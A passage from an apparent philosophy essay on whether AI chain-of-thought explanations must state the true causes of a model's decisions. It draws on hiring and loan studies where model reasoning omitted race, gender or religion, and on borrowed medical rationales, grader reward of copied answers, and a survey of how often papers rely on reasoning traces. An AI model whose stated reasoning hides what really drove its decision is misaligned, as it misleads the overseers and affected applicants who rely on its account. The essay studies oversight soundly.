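A follower of de Regt could accept all three premises and still reject the conclusion, because they could say an overseer's account has to be effective but doesn't have to be true. However, trace C stops being effective once the note is gone, and overseers make decisions about situations they have not yet seen. They usually can't list in advance which causes will vary in those situations, so they can't rely on an account merely because it has worked so far.

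The corrected argument supports the narrower conclusion that when an overseer relies on a text for her beliefs about why a model behaves as it does, the text must be accurate about the causes that matter to her decision.

### A true account that nobody can use

An argument of the same form supports an epistemic condition. A text can support an overseer's decision only if she can extract the information relevant to that decision, and she may be unable to do so even if the text is true. For example, an engineer with only a printout of every number the model computed would still need a text that meets the epistemic norms in Illari's *Mechanistic Explanation*.

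European data protection law combines the two conditions. In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that Dun & Bradstreet, which had used an automated process to assess a customer's credit, had to describe the procedure and principles "actually applied". Describing a plausible procedure that it had not used would not meet this requirement.

The rest of the requirement, as Malta's data protection regulator (the IDPC) quotes it, is that the customer must be able to understand which of their personal data the process used. According to SCL's *CJEU rules that data subjects are entitled to explanations*, a company cannot just hand over an algorithm. It may be appropriate to tell the customer how much the result would have changed with different data. An overseer gets this kind of information by removing the note and running the model again.

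The ruling concerns what companies owe to the people they assess, and a court cannot settle what makes an explanation good. But the customer must also decide whether to challenge the assessment. They might challenge the wrong thing if the explanation is false, and would have nothing to challenge if they couldn't understand it.

People usually notice when they can't use a text, but not when it is false. The engineer with the printout knows she needs other evidence, whereas a reader of trace C thinks she already has the answer. Human overseers therefore have reason to worry more about falsehood. This reasoning applies less to automated monitors, which may give a verdict even when they aren't competent to judge. When Li and colleagues' jury of language models failed to recognise most of the incorrect security analyses, the remedy was a better jury. Li and colleagues warn that people who blame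 the traces for such failures may waste effort making the traces longer or more explicit.

### A hiring decision

The need for true causes is clearest when a model's decision depends on something its reasoning never mentions. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, asked models whether to interview job applicants, using the same CVs with different names to signal race and gender. Instructions not to discriminate worked well in simple prompts. The researchers then added realistic details, such as the company's name and a description of its culture, or told the models to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Interview rates then differed by up to 12%, favouring Black over white candidates and women over men.

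In one such setting, Claude Sonnet 4 chose to interview Black and female candidates at a 10–11% higher rate. Karvonen and Marks examined the 63 CVs on which its decision changed with the candidate's apparent race or gender, and the model's reasoning never mentioned either. If its decisions vary between runs, some of those 63 may have changed by chance, but chance would not produce such a consistent difference in interview rates.

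A manager who read one of these traces would probably be satisfied. Its neutral-sounding reasons would make the decision seem predictable, and the manager could use them to answer a rejected candidate who asked what was wrong with her CV. On the looser epistemic and communicative views, the trace would be a good explanation. Some of the reasons may even have affected the decision, since a name is more likely to change the outcome for a borderline candidate than for a very strong one.

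However, the employer has to decide whether to keep using the model, and the trace omits the cause that matters most to that decision, which the ontic condition requires it to disclose. A monitor would not help either if the trace contained no sign of that cause. For other models that showed a difference, Karvonen and Marks checked the written justifications with a keyword search and a GPT-4o review, and neither found any mention of race or gender. They needed pairs of nearly identical CVs to detect the influence.

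Karvonen and Marks then tried to remove the bias. In four open-weight models, they identified patterns of internal activity that differed with race or gender and shifted them to a neutral midpoint. The difference in interview rates fell below 2.5% in every case and usually below 1%. The method also worked when they replaced the names with college affiliations. The models had favoured candidates from Howard and Morehouse, both historically Black institutions, over candidates from Georgetown and Emory. An employer who read only the traces might have thought that removing names would be enough, or that the models were not biased.

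The experiments mostly left out job descriptions and compared only two racial groups and two genders, so the size of the effect could differ in real recruitment. But *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) found similar omissions by a more general method. A language model proposes factors that might affect a decision, and software adds each factor to the input or removes it. The researchers flag a factor if it shifts the decisions significantly and the model being tested cites it in no more than 30% of the cases where its decision changed.

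One study tested seven models on hiring, loans and university admissions. Claude Sonnet 4 approved loan applications 3.7 percentage points more often when they mentioned a minority religion, but cited religion in only 12.4% of the cases where its decision changed. In one pair of applications with identical finances, the model treated the debts as insurmountable in one and as outweighed by creditworthiness in the other.

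Their method probably misses some misleading traces. They count a trace as citing a factor even if it dismisses that factor as irrelevant, so a model could pass the test by writing that it was ignoring an applicant's religion when religion had in fact changed its decision.

Arcuschin and colleagues use "bias" to mean any systematic effect on decisions, fair or not. QwQ-32B favoured Spanish-speaking candidates by 4 percentage points, which might be proper for some jobs. An employer needs to know the true cause of a decision before she can consider whether it was a good reason, though knowing the cause doesn't settle that question.

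### A correct diagnosis with a borrowed rationale

A model may also give the right answer and support it with good reasons it did not use. Barez and colleagues describe a model that reaches a correct diagnosis by copying the answer from similar cases in its training data, then explains it with textbook medicine. Defenders of chains of thought say this explanation is still valuable because it helps the doctor understand and verify the diagnosis. Barez and colleagues reply that it may lead to too much trust and hide systematic errors.

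Both sides have a point. The textbook rationale may name the real causes of the patient's illness, and so satisfy even an ontic standard for explaining the illness, but it is false as an explanation of why the model gave that diagnosis. On the epistemic conception, the doctor should accept it as an explanation of the illness, provided that she can check it against the patient's symptoms and test results.

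But medical reasoning is seldom a proof. If the evidence makes the diagnosis likely but not certain, the doctor may become more confident because the model seems to have weighed the same evidence and agreed with her, though it never weighed that evidence. A hospital that wants to let the model diagnose patients unsupervised has even more reason to ask what actually caused its diagnoses, because the next patient might resemble the earlier cases in every respect except one that a textbook would treat as decisive.

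Suppose instead that the trace is faithful and the model's diagnoses are reliable. Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, argue that what the model relies on may still not be part of how the disease works. Their argument is about scientific models that researchers explain after training, not chains of thought, but it carries over.

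According to Oh and Jin, the judgment that an explanation is faithful is a descriptive verdict about what the model computes. The judgment that the model is reliable is partly justificatory, because a good record gives us some reason to believe its predictions. Scientists often want a justified claim about the structure of the phenomenon, such as the mechanism of a disease. The two verdicts together do not establish such a claim. We assess faithfulness by comparing the explanation with the model, and reliability by comparing the model's predictions with outcomes, and we cannot learn from either comparison whether the model works as the phenomenon does.

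One of their examples is a set of networks that detected COVID-19 from chest X-rays. The networks predicted well on test images from the same sources as their training images, but lost about half their performance on images from new hospitals. Explanation methods faithfully identified what the networks relied on, including the markers that show which side of the image is left or right. These markers helped distinguish infected from healthy patients because the two groups' images had come from different sources.

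More testing exposed that mistake, but would not expose every such mistake. Suppose that in every hospital anyone can test, staff position sick patients differently from healthy ones for X-rays. A model that relied on positioning would make the same predictions as one that relied on signs of disease in the lungs. To tell the models apart, researchers would need a sick patient positioned like a healthy one, and they would have to know enough about the illness to think of this test. Oh and Jin add that even a model that predicted a phenomenon perfectly in every possible case might do so by a process quite unlike the one that produces the phenomenon.

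This does not weaken the case for an ontic condition on chains of thought. An overseer who asks why the model gave its diagnosis wants the descriptive verdict, and Oh and Jin think a faithful explanation can provide it. Their argument limits what she can infer about the disease from the explanation. They allow that the explanation may suggest a hypothesis worth investigating, if other evidence supports it.

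### Grading the steps in training

A grader that scores each reasoning step during training also needs a standard for a good step. Young cites research finding that scoring individual steps, known as process supervision, improves mathematical reasoning more than scoring only the final answer. He takes this as a reason to find out whether the steps reflect the model's actual computation.

Whether that matters depends on what the developers want. If they only want more correct answers, the grader can check whether each step is valid, as the mathematician checks a proof, and the developers can then measure whether the model's answers have improved. The training could succeed even if the steps had little to do with how the model reached its answers. Barez and colleagues cite a finding that models trained on random or corrupted reasoning can perform about as well as those trained on correct reasoning.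 Better answers are therefore not good evidence that the model has learned to reason the way its text suggests.

Developers may instead want the model to reach its answers in an approved way, for instance by calculating a perimeter rather than copying it. Grading then has to depend on what the model did. If the grader gives full marks for a derivation by Pythagoras when the model copied 30 from a correct note, training will tend to reinforce the copying along with the derivation, because both were part of the behaviour that earned the reward. Under an ontic standard the grader would withhold the marks, but it can't apply that standard just by reading the steps.

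A grader that rewards whatever it finds clear and convincing would be even worse than a careless reader, who makes only one mistake about trace C. The grader would encourage the model to write more traces like C whenever they were easier to produce than true ones.

### How much researchers rely on the text

The survey of 1,000 papers by Barez and colleagues offers a useful way to tell when a use of the text requires true causes. It sorts papers into five levels:

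- L0: The paper makes no claim that chains of thought help to interpret models.
- L1: It mentions interpretability only as framing, for instance as an adjective in the abstract.
- L2: It presents chains of thought to people as explanations, but its main results do not rely on them.
- L3: Part of its method treats the text as an account of the model's computation, for instance when researchers diagnose errors by reading it.
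- L4: It relies on the text for safety, for instance to detect deception or to argue that a system is safe enough to deploy.

Barez and colleagues call levels L3 and L4 load-bearing. They put 18.6% of the papers at L3 and 3.1% at L4, for the total of 21.7%. Another 15.2% were at L2, so the remaining 63.1% made at most a rhetorical claim.

To separate L2 from L3, the classifier had to consider which of a paper's claims would be false if someone proved that chains of thought do not reflect the model's computation. An overseer can apply the same test to her own use of a text. The mathematician who checks every line could still rely on the text after such a proof, but an employer who had kept a hiring model because its reasoning never mentioned race would lose her only reason for trusting it.

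The way a rationale is used can change level even if its text stays the same. A hospital that shows doctors a rationale beside each diagnosis is at L2 as long as nobody treats the rationale as evidence about the model. An engineer who reads a rationale to find out why a diagnosis was wrong is using it at L3. If a manager cites the rationales as a reason to stop having a second doctor check the results, the hospital has reached L4. L2 is not always harmless, though, because people who are told that a system explains its decisions will naturally rely on the explanations.

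L4 is also too broad for this purpose because it includes monitoring, which can succeed even when the text is unfaithful, as Barez and colleagues accept elsewhere. If chains of thought turned out not to reflect the computation, that would undermine an argument that a system is safe because its reasoning is visible, but a monitor's good test results would still be evidence that the monitor works.

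The survey covered the most recent papers, from April 2024 to June 2025, that mentioned chains of thought in the abstract and were at least eight pages long. GPT-4o classified each one using up to 12,000 characters of excerpts, including the abstract, the conclusion and passages around words such as "interpretability". The survey assigned papers without any such words directly to L0.

The 21.7% figure for load-bearing papers may be too high. The researchers classified 100 of the papers by hand without seeing GPT-4o's labels, and their labels were within one level of GPT-4o's for 80. GPT-4o labeled 10 papers load-bearing that the human annotator did not. If the sample was typical, GPT-4o labeled about 22 of the 100 load-bearing, so the annotator disagreed with nearly half of those labels. By the annotator's judgment, the true figure could be closer to 12% than to 21.7%, though it would be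 higher if GPT-4o also missed some load-bearing papers.

Nine of those 10 disagreements concerned papers that used chains of thought within a method, for instance as a reward signal, but made no explicit claim about interpretability. GPT-4o's instructions listed rewarding individual steps as an example of L3, whereas the annotator counted only explicit claims. Neither rule seems right for every paper. A paper that rewards valid steps depends on faithfulness if it claims to have improved how the model reasons, but not if it claims only better answers.

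The July 2025 version of the paper reported that about 25% of papers explicitly treat chains of thought as an interpretability technique, which is not quite the same as relying on them. Barez and colleagues also examined 276 papers that were mainly about interpretability. Only 20 used chains of thought as the means of interpretation, and 165 did not use them at all. Researchers who specialise in interpreting models seem to rely little on chains of thought.

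### People also misreport their reasons

Demanding true causes from models may seem unfair, since people often fail to give them. Barez and colleagues cite a paper by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, who showed that people often give plausible but inaccurate explanations of their own decisions. In other studies, patients with a severed connection between the halves of the brain would explain actions started by one half, although the other half, which controls speech, had no access to the real cause.

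*Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (Zerilli, Knott and colleagues, 2019) objects more generally that we may be holding automated decisions to an unrealistic standard because we overestimate how transparent people are. Hill's *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics* divides the argument into two premises: opaque AI systems are at least as transparent as human decision-makers, and if so, it is a mistake to worry that they should be more transparent. Hill rejects the argument, and Günther and Kasirzadeh's *Algorithmic and human decision making* defends a higher standard for algorithms in some situations.

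Even if the first premise is true, the second is doubtful. A fault that people have can still do harm in a machine. An employer who wrongly believes that race played no part in a decision will make the same mistake whether a recruiter or a model misled her.

Barez and colleagues give three replies. They first point out that we can cross-examine people in critical domains against direct evidence, such as documents and professional licences, whereas researchers often use chains of thought without any such check. This is a fair criticism of how researchers use the text and a good reason to test it, but it does not show that models need a higher standard. In one respect, models are easier to cross-examine than people, because an overseer can give a model the same CV under a different name, whereas a recruiter would remember the first one.

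Their next reply is that people do not normally learn to separate what they say from what they think, while training can lead a model to hide its objectives, whether or not developers intend it. This overstates the contrast, since recruiters learn which reasons they can safely give. But training can act directly on a model's written reasoning, and the result appears in every copy of the model. The reply is strongest where graders score the reasoning, because relying on the text can make it less reliable. It gives less reason to distrust a model's text if developers never trained the model on judgments of its reasoning.

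Finally, they argue that making chains of thought match the computation is feasible because we are permitted to inspect a model's internal activity, whereas we are not permitted to inspect people's thoughts at will. But permission does not make the task feasible, since Barez and colleagues themselves say that detailed methods for examining networks need a lot of resources and scale poorly, and Li and colleagues looked seven times without finding how an authority's influence worked. The argument does show that asking for true causes does not wrong a model as it might wrong a person. An overseer can often test for these causes by changing the prompt, without looking inside the network.

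Another difference is that we rarely trust people on their explanations alone. A hospital can rely on a doctor who explains herself badly because it knows her record and training, and has long experience of how doctors go wrong. If it had comparable evidence about a model, it could put less weight on the model's written reasoning, but when it has little other evidence, it needs that reasoning to be true.
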